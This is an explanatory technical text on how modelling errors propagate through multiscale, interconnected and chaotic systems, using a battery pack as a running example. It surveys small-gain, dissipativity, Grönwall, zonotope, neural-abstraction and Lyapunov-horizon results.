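The stack has three levels. The lowest describes a single crystal, in which layers of atoms slip past one another or flip into a mirror-image arrangement (twinning). The middle level averages over 128 crystal grains and reduces the result to the four parameters of the Johnson-Cook model, a standard formula for the strength of metal under fast deformation. The top level uses these parameters in a simulation that divides the plate into 70,000 elements and computes the bulge.

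The uncertain inputs were the stresses at which three kinds of slip, and twinning, begin. Published measurements of these disagree widely, so the team chose ranges that cover them:

| Mechanism | Stress at which it begins (megapascals) |
|---|---|
| Basal slip | 0.44 to 4.16 |
| Prismatic slip | 17.0 to 50.0 |
| Pyramidal slip | 27.76 to 86.0 |
| Twinning | 1.86 to 11.7 |

They computed a *modulus of continuity* for each pair of input and output, instead of one amplification factor per level. This modulus is the largest change in the output when that input changes by at most δ. It need not be proportional to δ, so it levels off if the output does, whereas a bound based on a fixed factor keeps growing with δ. Using a separate modulus for each pair also avoids combining inputs measured in different units.

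To estimate how much one of the stresses could alter the bulge, they took its largest effect on each of the four Johnson-Cook parameters, calculated how much a change of that size in each parameter could alter the bulge, and added the four results. A theorem by Topcu and colleagues (2011) guarantees that the sum is never smaller than the true effect. They didn't have to run the whole stack repeatedly to find its worst case, which usually takes too much computation.

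Uncertainty about pyramidal slip contributed the most to the bound on the bulge, followed by prismatic slip, basal slip and twinning. Most of the uncertainty about slip passed through one Johnson-Cook parameter, which describes how strength depends on the speed of deformation. An engineer can use these results to decide which measurement to improve and which link between the levels to examine.

The theorem gives a rigorous upper bound, but it needs the exact maximum change at every level. Liu and colleagues searched for these maxima with a genetic algorithm, a search method that can miss the highest value, so their calculated bounds are only estimates of the proved bound. They nonetheless call the calculated bounds rigorous, as does *Multiscale modeling of materials* (2021), an overview of the same framework.

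The error budget is also incomplete, because it carries the uncertainty in the four stresses upwards but treats the models as exact. In the chain formula, this is equivalent to setting the upper levels' own errors to zero. For example, the Johnson-Cook formula fits the crystal model well but not perfectly, and the budget leaves out the difference. Liu and colleagues say they meant the material model to demonstrate the method, not to describe magnesium accurately, though they judge the resulting bounds tight enough for engineering use.

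A chain that began with atoms would also need error figures for the atomic simulations. Two common methods are density functional theory, which calculates the behaviour of electrons, and molecular dynamics, which follows the motion of atoms. *Uncertainty Quantification in Atomistic Modeling of Metals* (Gabriel, Paulson and colleagues, 2020) found that researchers rarely report the uncertainty of either, although studies in the preceding decade had begun to fill the gap. Without those figures, e₁ is unknown, and it is the error that is multiplied by the most amplification factors.

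### Modules that feed back into one another

Liu and colleagues' method and the chain formula both exclude closed loops. The battery contains such a loop. If one module computes the heat of the reactions and another computes the cell's temperature, each module's output is an input to the other.

Let e₁ and e₂ be the modules' own errors. Let g₁ be the *gain* of module 1, the most by which it multiplies an error arriving from module 2, and let g₂ be the gain in the other direction. The total errors then satisfy

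E₁ ≤ e₁ + g₁E₂ and E₂ ≤ e₂ + g₂E₁.

Putting the second inequality into the first gives

E₁ ≤ e₁ + g₁e₂ + g₁g₂E₁.

If E₁ is finite and g₁g₂ is less than one, we can move the last term to the left and divide:

E₁ ≤ (e₁ + g₁e₂)/(1 − g₁g₂).

This is the *small-gain* bound. An error that goes once around the loop returns g₁g₂ times as large, and dividing by 1 − g₁g₂ adds up the error from all the trips. If both own errors are 0.01 °C, the bound is 0.02 °C when both gains are 0.5, 0.1 °C when both are 0.9, and 1 °C when both are 0.99. Once the product g₁g₂ reaches one, the inequality holds for every E₁ and so gives no bound. If the gains are near one, an engineer therefore needs to know them very precisely. Knowing only that they lie between 0.8 and 1 gives no bound, because their product could be one.

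A module's gain can be calculated from simpler facts about it. Suppose a module carries over at most a fraction Lₓ of its own error from one step to the next and adds at most Lᵤ times the error in its inputs. Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues use a result that gives such a module a gain of Lᵤ/(1 − Lₓ), provided Lₓ is below one. If a cell model keeps 80% of its temperature error each minute and adds 10% of the incoming error, its gain is 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

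*Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems* (Rungger and Zamani, 2015) extends the small-gain approach to networks of any number of modules, each with its own simplified model. The mismatch between a module and its simplified model is described by a *simulation function*, whose value limits the difference between their outputs. This value shrinks on its own over time, but mismatches from other modules push it up, and control inputs can too. The method requires the gain around every loop in the network to stay below one. If all the effects are proportional, engineers can collect them in a matrix and check that its spectral radius is below one, which means that repeatedly multiplying the errors by the matrix shrinks them toward zero.

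Their example has four linear modules with ten state variables altogether, which they reduce to four. They report a spectral radius of 0.19 and prove that, from matching starting states and with control inputs of at most 0.1, the outputs of the full and reduced networks never differ by more than 0.85. (The connection strength printed in the example is 0.5, which would give a spectral radius of about 0.48. The reported figures fit a strength of 0.2.)

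A bound of 0.85 is large for this task because two of the outputs had to stay inside a square ring that reached from −6 to 6 but was only one unit wide. Rungger and Zamani also give a tighter bound, calculated by tracking each module's error separately. The reduction was necessary because their software could not have designed a controller for all ten variables.

### When the gains are too large

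A network can fail the small-gain test and still work perfectly well, because a gain records the size of an effect but not its direction. Suppose a controller lowers the current whenever the cells run hot, so that an error in temperature leads to an opposing change in heat. Write x₁ and x₂ for the two modules' errors, now with their signs, and a₁ and a₂ for the parts the modules add themselves. Then

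x₁ = a₁ − g₁x₂ and x₂ = a₂ + g₂x₁,

so that x₁ = (a₁ − g₁a₂)/(1 + g₁g₂). If both gains are 2 and the modules add at most 0.01 °C each, x₁ is at most 0.03/5 = 0.006 °C. The small-gain formula gives nothing here, as the product of the gains is 4.

This calculation assumes that the correction acts immediately. If each module responds one step late, the same loop multiplies an error by −4 every two steps, and the temperature swings increasingly far in both directions. A usable method has to account for both direction and timing.

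*Dissipativity* methods do this by assigning each module a measure of stored error and limiting how fast it can grow, depending on the mismatches that enter and leave the module. The engineer then uses the matrix that describes the wiring to check that these limits cancel across the network, so that the total stored error cannot build up. *Compositional abstraction for networks of control systems* (Zamani and Arcak, 2016) constructs simplified models in this way. In its example, a network of linear systems, the method works without any condition on the number of modules or their gains. This result depends on the wiring and would not hold for a network in which modules reinforce each other's errors.

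*Compositional Abstraction of Large-Scale Stochastic Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani, 2019) also allows modules that are unstable when they run alone. In one example, the first of two modules multiplies its state by 1.01 at every step. The wiring feeds part of that state back with the opposite sign, which lowers the factor to 0.61. Over two steps, the factor is 0.29, including the effect that travels through the other module and back. The method therefore compares the network with its simplified model only once every few steps. As a result, the error bound doesn't cover the steps in between, and the controller may act only once in each interval. This could be a serious drawback for a battery that can overheat between two checks.

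The same paper applies dissipativity to larger networks. One is a ring road of 50 cells, where the controller has to keep the density below 20 vehicles per cell. Another has 500 nonlinear modules, all connected to one another. For this network, the method gives a guaranteed bound on the probabilistic distance between the network's outputs and those of its simplified model.

*Compositional Abstraction-Based Synthesis for Interconnected Systems* (Saoud, Jagtap and colleagues, 2020) does without both conditions by letting each module's input in the combined model differ from its neighbour's actual output by up to a chosen amount μ. A loop then needs no special treatment, because the model already includes every mismatch up to that size. But a larger μ permits more behaviours, so the combined model becomes less precise, and a controller that satisfies the safety specification may no longer exist.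 Saoud and colleagues tested the approach on a small direct-current power grid and a road network.

More recent work tries to put such rules into a single algebra. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) starts from *Lyapunov functions*. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a system, zero at the intended resting state and positive everywhere else. For a cell that should settle at 25 °C, the number could be the square of the temperature's distance from 25 °C. If the number always falls, the system returns to rest. When there are outside disturbances, the number has to fall only while it is large compared with the disturbance.

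In Capucci and Myers's framework, each module has a certificate, made up of an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. The wiring also needs a certificate, which requires that the modules' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply what each module assumes. A connection may use up some of a module's tendency to return to rest, an amount they call the *slack*. Slacks add when engineers join certified parts, and the total must be less than the full tendency. In the simplest case, where each slack is a fixed fraction, the fractions must sum to less than one. Two connections with slacks of 0.4 each leave 0.2, so a third connection with the same slack would invalidate the certificate.

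The algebra covers levels as well as wiring. If a coarse model has a certificate, and a rule maps every run of a finer model exactly onto a run of the coarse one, the finer model inherits the certificate. But the battery's levels match only approximately, so engineers would have to account for each level's error separately, perhaps as another disturbance. Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to future work.

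## Carrying error forward in time

The battery's three levels together add at most 0.17 °C of error in one minute. The next minute's calculation starts from that slightly wrong temperature and adds up to 0.17 °C more. How long the 5 °C margin lasts depends on whether the battery's physics makes the existing error grow or shrink each minute, and by how much.

### One step at a time

To keep the algebra simple, treat the pack's temperature as its whole state. Let F be the rule by which the real temperature changes over a minute, and G the model's rule. Suppose the real temperature is x, the model's is y, and the two differ by at most Eₜ after t minutes. A minute later they differ by

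|F(x) − G(y)| ≤ |F(x) − F(y)| + |F(y) − G(y)|.

The last term is the error the model makes when it starts from a correct temperature, which is at most e = 0.17 °C. The term before it compares two real packs that start up to Eₜ apart. If a minute of real physics multiplies such a difference by at most a, then

Eₜ₊₁ ≤ aEₜ + e.

Starting from E₀ = 0 and applying this n times gives

Eₙ ≤ e(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = e(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1),

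or simply ne if a = 1. This is the chain formula for a stack of n levels, with minutes in place of levels.

The battery's a depends on how much heat a warmer pack loses and gains. Suppose that a pack 1 °C warmer than another loses an extra 0.15 °C to the air each minute, while its faster side reactions add 0.05 °C. Then a = 1 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.9. In a hotter pack the side reactions speed up more steeply. If they add 0.15 °C, a is 1, and if they add 0.25 °C, a is 1.1. The error bound in degrees is then:

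| Minutes | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.70 | 2.71 |
| 14 | 1.31 | 2.38 | 4.76 |
| 15 | 1.35 | 2.55 | 5.40 |
| 29 | 1.62 | 4.93 | 25.3 |
| 30 | 1.63 | 5.10 | 28.0 |
| 60 | 1.70 | 10.2 | 516 |

With a = 0.9, the error levels off at e/(1 − a) = 1.7 °C, so the margin holds indefinitely. With a = 1, it holds for 29 minutes, and with a = 1.1, for only 14 minutes.

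A chemistry model ten times as accurate would lower the error per minute to 0.116 °C. With a = 1, that would extend the 29 minutes to 43. With a = 1.1, it would extend the 14 minutes to 17, a gain of three minutes for years of laboratory work. With the old chemistry model, slightly better cooling that lowered a from 1.1 to 1.05 would add four minutes.

The reason is that accuracy enters the time limit only through a logarithm. For a margin M and a above one, the bound stays below M as long as

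n < ln(1 + (a − 1)M/e)/ln a.

With a = 1.1, each tenfold cut in the *total* error per minute adds at most about 24 minutes.

An error in the starting temperature adds aⁿE₀ to the bound. If the thermometer can be off by half a degree, the 14 minutes shrink to 11. With a = 0.9, the starting error decays and hardly matters after half an hour.

A single value of a has to cover the worst minute of the run, so the bound can be looser than necessary. If the engineers can prove that the pack stays cool for the first ten minutes, with a = 0.9, and only then gets hot enough for a = 1.1, the margin lasts 19 minutes instead of 14. A controller that measures the temperature and corrects for it can lower a, but in a chaotic system the average growth factor stays above one over a long run.

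### Continuous time

Many physical models give a rate of change at each moment instead of a rule for predicting the state a minute later. Let e now be the largest error in the model's rate, in degrees per minute. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the true rate, so the true rates at two states a distance d apart differ by at most Ld.

Over a short time h, a gap between model and reality grows by a factor of at most about 1 + Lh, and the model adds at most about eh of new error. The recursion then gives, after n such steps,

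E ≤ eh((1 + Lh)ⁿ − 1)/(Lh) = (e/L)((1 + Lh)ⁿ − 1).

If the total time T = nh stays fixed while the steps get ever shorter, (1 + Lh)ⁿ approaches exp(LT), and the bound becomes

E(T) ≤ (e/L)(exp(LT) − 1).

This is the *Grönwall bound*. A starting error E₀ adds E₀exp(LT) to it. If error grows by a factor of 1.1 per minute, L = ln 1.1, or about 0.095 per minute.

Asarin, Dang and Girard (2007), in *Hybridization methods for the analysis of nonlinear systems*, apply this bound to models built from simple pieces. They divide the range of possible states into small pieces and replace the nonlinear rule in each piece with a linear one that agrees with it at the corners. The remaining mismatch becomes an unknown input of limited size. The resulting model is a sound over-approximation because, for any run of the original, some choice of that input reproduces it. The Grönwall bound also limits how far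 the model's extra runs can stray from the original run with the same starting state, which soundness alone doesn't do.

The error in the rate falls with the square of the piece size, provided the original rule is smooth enough. Suppose the battery's 0.17 °C came entirely from the pieces being too large. Halving their edges would cut it to a quarter, and with a = 1.1 the 14 minutes would become 26. Halving them again would give 40. Each halving adds roughly the same time, but the number of pieces doubles once for every variable in the state. A pack model with one temperature needs twice as many pieces, and a cell model with a hundred temperatures needs 2^100 times as many. The method also cuts each box into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). With seven variables, a single box yields 5,040 simplices.

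The Grönwall bound can also be too pessimistic because L measures the size of an effect but not its direction. For example, if a cell closes a tenth of its distance to room temperature every minute, differences between two such cells shrink, yet L is 0.1 and the bound grows exponentially. With e = 0.17 °C per minute, the bound passes 5 °C in under 14 minutes, although the real error never exceeds 1.7 °C. An engineer can avoid this by replacing L with the one-sided Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a difference can *grow*. Here it is −0.1, and the same formula becomes 1.7(1 − exp(−0.1T)), which levels off at 1.7 °C.

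Asarin and colleagues get a permanent guarantee in a different way. Suppose every real run that starts in some region comes close to a resting set, called an attractor, within a time T. If the Grönwall bound is small enough over 2T, then the model's runs are also close to the attractor from T to 2T. For any later moment, they repeat the argument from the model's state a time T earlier, which was already close to the attractor, so they never need to bound the error over more than 2T.

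This can require very high accuracy. If the cooling cell starts up to 7.4 °C from room temperature, it comes within 1 °C after 20 minutes. To keep the model's runs within 2 °C of room temperature from then on, Asarin and colleagues' proof requires an error of less than 0.002 °C per minute. With the one-sided constant, the runs eventually stay within that range even with an error of 0.2 °C per minute. The proof's requirement is a hundred times stricter than necessary because it ignores the direction of the effect.

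### Slack from storing sets of states

When the state has several variables, a verifier has to store a set of possible states, and the shape it uses can overestimate that set a little more at every step, which is called the wrapping effect. In the earlier example of a square that turns by 45 degrees each step, enclosing the set in an upright box each time raises a in the recursion from 1 to √2. After 20 steps the box's sides are 1,024 times as long, although the true set has not grown.

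A shrinking set can therefore appear to grow. If each step rotates the square by 45 degrees and scales it by 0.8, the box around it grows by a factor of 0.8√2, or about 1.13.

Shorter steps, which usually reduce numerical error, make the box grow more. A full turn in eight steps of 45 degrees enlarges the box by a factor of 16. With 36 steps of 10 degrees, the factor is about 200, and it approaches exp(2π), or about 535, as the steps shrink.

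In a battery model, heat flow between cells doesn't cause wrapping by itself, because warming one cell never cools another. The highest starting temperatures therefore lead to the highest later ones, and likewise for the lowest, so a box gives the exact range for each cell. A controller that reacts late does cause wrapping, because temperature and current then rise and fall out of step, which makes the set of possible states rotate.

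In the mid-1960s Ramon Moore, a pioneer of computing with intervals, approached the problem by changing the coordinates along with the set, so that the box turns too. *Zonotopes* take this further. A zonotope has a centre and a list of arrows, and it contains every point that can be reached by starting at the centre and adding each arrow multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. A square is a zonotope with two arrows, and the verifier can rotate it exactly by rotating both arrows.

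Each new error adds arrows to the zonotope. Suppose each step rotates the unit square by 45 degrees and also shifts each of its two numbers by up to 0.01. After 20 steps, the zonotope has 42 arrows and is 1.48 wide, which is the true width. The upright box is 1,073 wide. Over a long run, the zonotope has too many arrows to handle, so the verifier has to merge the smaller ones into a box, which brings back a little of the wrapping.

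Zonotopes have flat sides, so they fit poorly when a nonlinear system bends the set. *Taylor models* can represent curved sets because they describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small box that contains the polynomial's error. Only the box is subject to wrapping, so the calculation works well as long as the box stays small.

Taylor models, the better method of storage, can postpone a blow-up in the error without preventing it. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) reports benchmark results for Flow*, a well-established tool based on Taylor models. On a jet engine model, Flow* used polynomials of order 10 and proved safety up to time 1.5 after 1.3 seconds of computing. On a model named Exponential, whose equations nest several functions inside one another, it used order 30 and ran for 1,034 seconds, but the error blew up before time 1.0.

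### Feeding a learned model its own predictions

An AI system that plans with a learned model applies it again and again, using each prediction as the next input. Researchers call the resulting growth of error *compounding error*. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound on it for a fixed sequence of actions. If the model's error over a single step is at most Δ for every state and action, its error after n steps is at most

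Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

This is the battery's recursion, extended to random systems by measuring error between probability distributions. K is the smaller of the real system's and the model's amplification factors. Either factor gives a valid bound because the triangle inequality can be applied through either G(x) or F(y). For deterministic linear models the bound is tight, meaning no smaller formula would be true in every case.

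In other settings the bound can be very loose. Asadi and colleagues give the example of an agent moving between the squares of a grid, where K is 2 because an obstacle can block the agent on one square and not on the next. On a four-by-three grid, no two squares are more than 5 moves apart. With Δ = 0.1, the bound is 3.1 moves after five steps and 6.3 after six, which is more than the largest possible error.

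*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls "horizon-squared compounding error" a major issue of model learning. The square arises even without amplification (K = 1), because the error after t steps can be tΔ, and these errors add up to about Δn²/2 over a plan of n steps. The survey attributes the problem mainly to training for prediction accuracy without constraining the model, and one remedy it describes is to limit the model's K.

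It is tempting to take this remedy to its limit and train a model with K = 0.9, so that the bound levels off whatever the real system does. But Δ has to hold everywhere, and that becomes impossible if the real system pushes states apart. Suppose the real pack turns a difference of d degrees into 1.1d, while the model turns it into at most 0.9d. The model is off by at most Δ at each of the two temperatures, so

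1.1d ≤ 0.9d + 2Δ,

which means that d is at most 10Δ. A model accurate to 0.17 °C could then cover a range of only 1.7 °C. Limiting K removes amplification that training introduced by accident, but it can't remove what is in the physics.

### Networks with a proved error

Asadi and colleagues' bound starts from a value of Δ that someone has to prove. Abate and colleagues show how to prove such a value for a network that imitates known equations. They train a small network N on samples of the true rate of change f. A solver then searches the whole region of interest for a state at which N is off by more than ε. If it finds one, they add that state and others near it to the training data and train again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the model becomes

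dx/dt = N(x) + d,

where d may be anything up to size ε at every moment. They call this a *neural abstraction*. Every run of the original that stays in the region is also a run of the abstraction, since one can choose d at each moment to be the difference between f and N. The abstraction is therefore sound for any length of time, but the set of states it permits may widen as the run goes on.

The network divides the region into pieces and uses a linear rule in each. Asarin and colleagues' method does the same with a uniform grid. Because training chooses the pieces, the network needs only a few, between 6 and 32 on the six benchmarks.

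All six models have at most three variables. Abate and colleagues proved each one safe up to a time between 1.0 and 2.0, using 19 to 308 seconds of computing. Flow* was faster on the jet engine and on a steam governor. It failed on the Exponential model, as described above. Because it relies on derivatives, it gave no result on three models whose rates can change infinitely steeply.

Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023), in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, compared networks that are constant on each piece, linear on each piece, or smooth. They computed the reachable states over one second for models with up to six variables. The error bounds on the rate, summed over all variables and averaged over ten runs, include these:

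| Benchmark | Constant pieces | Linear pieces | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank, 1 variable | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Water tank, 4 variables | 2.57 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Water tank, 6 variables | not tried | 1.30 | not tried |

For example, the level x of the simplest tank follows dx/dt = 1.5 − √x. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so L is infinite and the Grönwall bound gives no finite limit on the error. But a fuller tank always fills more slowly, so a difference between two levels never grows. The abstraction's rate can be wrong by at most 2ε, with one ε from the network's own error and one from d. With linear pieces, its level after one second is therefore off by at most 0.18, when the true level, starting from empty, is about 0.84. That may be accurate enough to show that the tank doesn't overflow, but not to control the level finely.

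With four variables, the proved error bound for the network with constant pieces was 2.57, which is worse than the 2.0 achievable without a network. Each of the four rates varies over a range of width 1, so a constant in the middle of each range would be off by at most 0.5, or 2.0 in total. Edwards and colleagues attribute the poor result to their training method for this type of network, which works less well with more variables.

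The smooth networks were the most accurate, but they took longer to analyse. For one two-variable model, computing the reachable states took 266 seconds on average with a smooth network and 4 seconds with linear pieces.

### Larger networks and longer predictions

Checking the error over the whole region takes most of the time in Abate and colleagues' method. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues sped up this step in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025). They divided the region into boxes and replaced f in each box with a linear approximation and a proven bound on its error. A solver for linear problems could then compare the network with this approximation. Where the result was inconclusive, they split the box and tried again. They certified a network for a seven-variable spacecraft model in 95 seconds, while the solver that Abate and colleagues had used timed out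 after an hour.

Network size still matters a great deal. Mathiesen and colleagues also trained a network with 4.2 million parameters to imitate the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable example of chaos, and a network with 67,000 parameters to imitate the larger one. Proving that the two networks agree to within 0.6 took 89 hours and more than 3.5 million boxes. The proof does not limit how far either network is from the Lorenz equations.

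These certificates bound the error at a single moment, so bounding it over a longer prediction takes a further calculation. In another experiment, Mathiesen and colleagues bounded the error of a long prediction directly. Their network takes a starting state and returns the next 50 states together. It encodes the state as a longer list of numbers, multiplies the list by the same matrix once for each step, and decodes every result. They then tried to prove that the output was never off from the true trajectory by more than 0.1. The proof succeeded for 99.03% of the possible starting states. It failed for the rest, and the search found 29 counterexamples where the error did exceed 0.1.

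On test data, the same network had a mean squared error of 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. That figure alone would have given a developer no reason to expect errors above 0.1. A safety proof could still use the network if it also showed that the system never starts in the uncertified part.

Bounding the whole trajectory avoids the recursion, but amplification still increases computing time. If a small change in the starting state makes a large difference to the true trajectory 50 steps later, the proof needs many more boxes.

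Linear systems are far easier. The reduced models of Tran and colleagues come with error bounds that hold for all time:

| Work | System | Horizon | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Linear, around 1,000 variables | Unlimited | Error of the reduced model's outputs |
| Abate and colleagues | Nonlinear, up to 3 variables | 1.0 to 2.0 time units | No run reaches an unsafe state |
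| Edwards and colleagues | Nonlinear, up to 6 variables | 1 second | The set of reachable states |
| Mathiesen and colleagues, rates | Nonlinear, up to 7 variables | A single moment | Error of the network's rate |
| Mathiesen and colleagues, trajectories | A nonlinear benchmark | 50 steps | Error of at most 0.1 from 99.03% of starting states |

All the nonlinear results concern systems with known equations or, in the case of the compressed network, a known larger network. Many learned world models have neither to compare with. They also often predict in a *latent* space, where a compressed list of numbers, learned in training, represents the system's state. To convert an error bound in that space into degrees, an engineer needs to know how much the decoder can amplify an error. If the latent error is at most 0.01 and the decoder can multiply it by 50, the temperature may be off by up to 0.5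 °C.

Compression can also discard information that the proof depends on. As Wang and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. Suppose a model trained to charge quickly gives the same latent state to two packs whose hottest cells differ by 8 °C. Any temperature it decodes from that state will be wrong by at least 4 °C for one of them. That error uses up most of the battery's margin before the first minute has passed.

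## Estimating how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted

Better cooling can bring the battery's growth factor below one, after which its error levels off. In a *chaotic* system, errors shrink at some moments and grow at others, but growth outweighs shrinkage over any long period. The system's rules involve no randomness, and its states stay within fixed limits. Yet two runs that start almost identically move apart exponentially, until they are no more alike than two unrelated runs.

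Growing error alone doesn't make a system chaotic. In a hot battery pack with a factor of 1.1, differences grow because every temperature is rising without limit. A chaotic system's states stay within the same range forever, but we can't predict far ahead where in that range the system will be.

### From the exponent to the horizon

Let two runs be δ₀ apart at the start and δ(t) apart at time t. The *Lyapunov exponent* λ is the average exponential rate at which the gap grows:

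λ = lim (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀),

where δ₀ shrinks to zero first and t then grows without limit. The order matters. A gap of fixed size stops growing once it is as wide as the system's whole range, and its average growth rate over an infinite time would be zero. A system with several variables has several exponents, and the largest one sets the horizon, because almost every small error lies partly in the direction that grows fastest.

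While the gap is small, δ(t) is roughly δ₀exp(λt). Setting this equal to a tolerance Δ and solving for the time gives the *prediction horizon*:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The time 1/λ, in which an error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), is the *Lyapunov time*.

The standard example comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who in 1963 reduced the motion of a fluid heated from below to three equations:

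dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

Here x is the speed and direction of the fluid's circulation, and y and z describe temperature differences within it. A run circles one of two centres a few times, switches to the other, and later switches back, in a pattern that never repeats. One turn takes about three-quarters of a time unit.

The largest exponent of this system is about 0.906 per time unit, so the Lyapunov time is 1.1. With a tolerance of 1, which is about 2% of the range of z, the horizons are:

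| Starting error | Horizon (time units) |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 7.6 |
| One in a million | 15.2 |
| One in a billion | 22.9 |
| One in a trillion | 30.5 |

Each thousandfold improvement adds the same 7.6 time units, or about ten turns. Accepting an error ten times as large adds 2.5 units, the same as a tenfold improvement.

A model that is slightly wrong at every moment has a similar limit. If it adds error at a rate e and errors grow at a rate λ, the sum from the previous section is (e/λ)(exp(λT) − 1) after time T. Over a long forecast, this is about the error that a single starting error of e/λ would produce. So if an engineer measures the starting state to one part in a billion but uses equations that are wrong by one part in a million per time unit, the horizon is about 15 time units rather than 23.

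### A ball among disks, and other real cases

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how far ahead one can predict the path of a ball bouncing between three round disks. The essay appeared at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and is meant to show that chaos limits any intelligence, however capable.

Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and neighbouring disks are at least L = 5 cm apart. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d when it reaches a disk. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets a surface tilted by at least d/R relative to the one it should have met, and leaves at an angle that is wrong by at least 2d/R. By the time it has crossed 5 cm to the next disk, the path is off by at least 2Ld/R, or 5d. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the diameter of an atom, therefore grows to at least 5¹² times that after 12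 bounces, which is 2.4 cm. If one path hits a disk in the middle, the other misses it. (Heninger's introduction says the error is then as large as the disks themselves, but 2.4 cm exceeds only their radius. Exceeding the diameter takes a thirteenth bounce.)

The setting is simpler than a real machine. The board is flat and frictionless, the collisions lose no energy, and the starting velocity is known exactly. Heninger also ignores the error in direction that the ball carries from one bounce to the next. Including it raises the growth factor to about 6.9 for a ball going straight back and forth between two disks, and the error then reaches 2 cm after ten bounces.

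The diameter of an atom is better understood as a practical limit on how precisely anyone could place the ball, since the ball and the disks are made of vibrating atoms. Heninger's essay treats it as a limit in principle and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but that principle is far less restrictive for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, it would permit a starting error of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which allows about 22 bounces if the error grows fivefold at each bounce. The essay's conclusion barely changes, because making the start ten million times as precise adds only ten bounces.

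Heninger's result gives a lower bound on the error, rather than the usual upper bound, so it limits how long any forecast can stay accurate. A verifier could use such a result to learn early that a proof about the ball's exact path can't succeed.

Other chaotic systems have very different time scales. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) collects rough figures for several, though as a secondary source:

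| System | Lyapunov time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ball among disks | At most 0.62 bounces | Calculated from Heninger's factor of 5 |
| Chaotic activity of neurons | Typically under a second | AI Impacts |
| Earth's mantle, if it is chaotic | Probably at least 100,000 years | AI Impacts |
| Weather | No single value; forecasts fail beyond about 10 days | AI Impacts |

The weather figure is a prediction horizon because errors grow faster in small eddies than in large storms, and one exponent can't describe both. Chaos in the mantle doesn't hinder prediction on any time scale that people plan for. Earthquakes are still hard to predict, partly because they also depend on how quickly rock breaks.

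How long a copy of a chaotic system keeps matching the original depends on the copy's initial error as well as the Lyapunov time. If a copy of a brain started with errors of one part in a million and the Lyapunov time were half a second, the errors would take about 14 Lyapunov times, or seven seconds, to become as large as the signal. AI Impacts concludes from the figure for neurons that even a perfect copy would stop matching the original within a second wherever the brain's activity is chaotic, but this does not follow from the Lyapunov time alone. Both one second and seven seconds are far too short for a safety proof that depends on exactly what a person will do next, which is another reason to model people by a set of possible actions. AI Impacts also notes that parts of the brain behave non-chaotically in some conditions, and that chaos is hard to distinguish from noise in recordings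 of the whole brain.

### Why a proved bound usually fails sooner

The Lyapunov exponent is an average over a long run, but a bound that uses a single growth factor has to use the largest one that can occur anywhere. Suppose a system alternately triples an error and halves it. After ten steps the error is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as large as at the start. A bound that uses a factor of 3 for every step allows it to be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as large.

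The gap is wide for the Lorenz system too. When x, y and z are all zero, the fluid is at rest, but the slightest disturbance sets it in motion. Typical runs come arbitrarily close to this state from time to time. Near it, a small difference with components u, v and w in the three variables changes according to

du/dt = 10(v − u), dv/dt = 28u − v, dw/dt = −(8/3)w.

Half the squared length of the difference therefore changes at the rate −10u² + 38uv − v² − (8/3)w². For the worst mix of u and v, the length grows at a rate of 14.0 per time unit. The one-sided Lipschitz constant has to cover every state, so it is at least 14.0. The ordinary Lipschitz constant, which ignores direction, is at least 30.1.

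With a starting error of one in a million and a tolerance of 1, the choice of rate makes this much difference:

| Rate used | Value per time unit | Horizon (time units) |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov exponent | 0.906 | 15.2 |
| One-sided Lipschitz constant | At least 14.0 | At most 0.98 |
| Ordinary Lipschitz constant | At least 30.1 | At most 0.46 |

When errors grow at a rate of 14.0, making the starting error a thousand times smaller extends the prediction by only half a time unit, compared with 7.6 time units at the average rate.

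Part of this gap would remain even with the best possible bound. Two runs can start a millionth apart on opposite sides of the resting state, so that the fluid begins to turn clockwise in one and anticlockwise in the other. Differences near that state grow at a rate of 11.8 along the most unstable direction, so the two runs are 1 apart after about 1.2 time units. No bound that covers every starting state can guarantee more than 1.2 units for this starting error, whatever method the verifier uses or however it measures distance. The figure of 15 describes a typical run and isn't guaranteed for any particular one.

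If the starting state is known and lies well away from the resting state, most of the gap is slack. The verifier can then calculate how much each part of the expected route stretches an error, instead of applying the worst factor throughout. Taylor models do something like this. While the set of possible states is small, the bound can grow at nearly the true rate. Once the set extends close to the resting state, the verifier has to allow for runs that go to either side, and the bound widens quickly.

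### When the equations are slightly wrong

Forecasters often respond to chaos by giving probabilities. They run the model from many slightly different starting states and count how often each outcome occurs. Weather services do this when they give a 30% chance of rain. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that the method works only if the model's equations are right.

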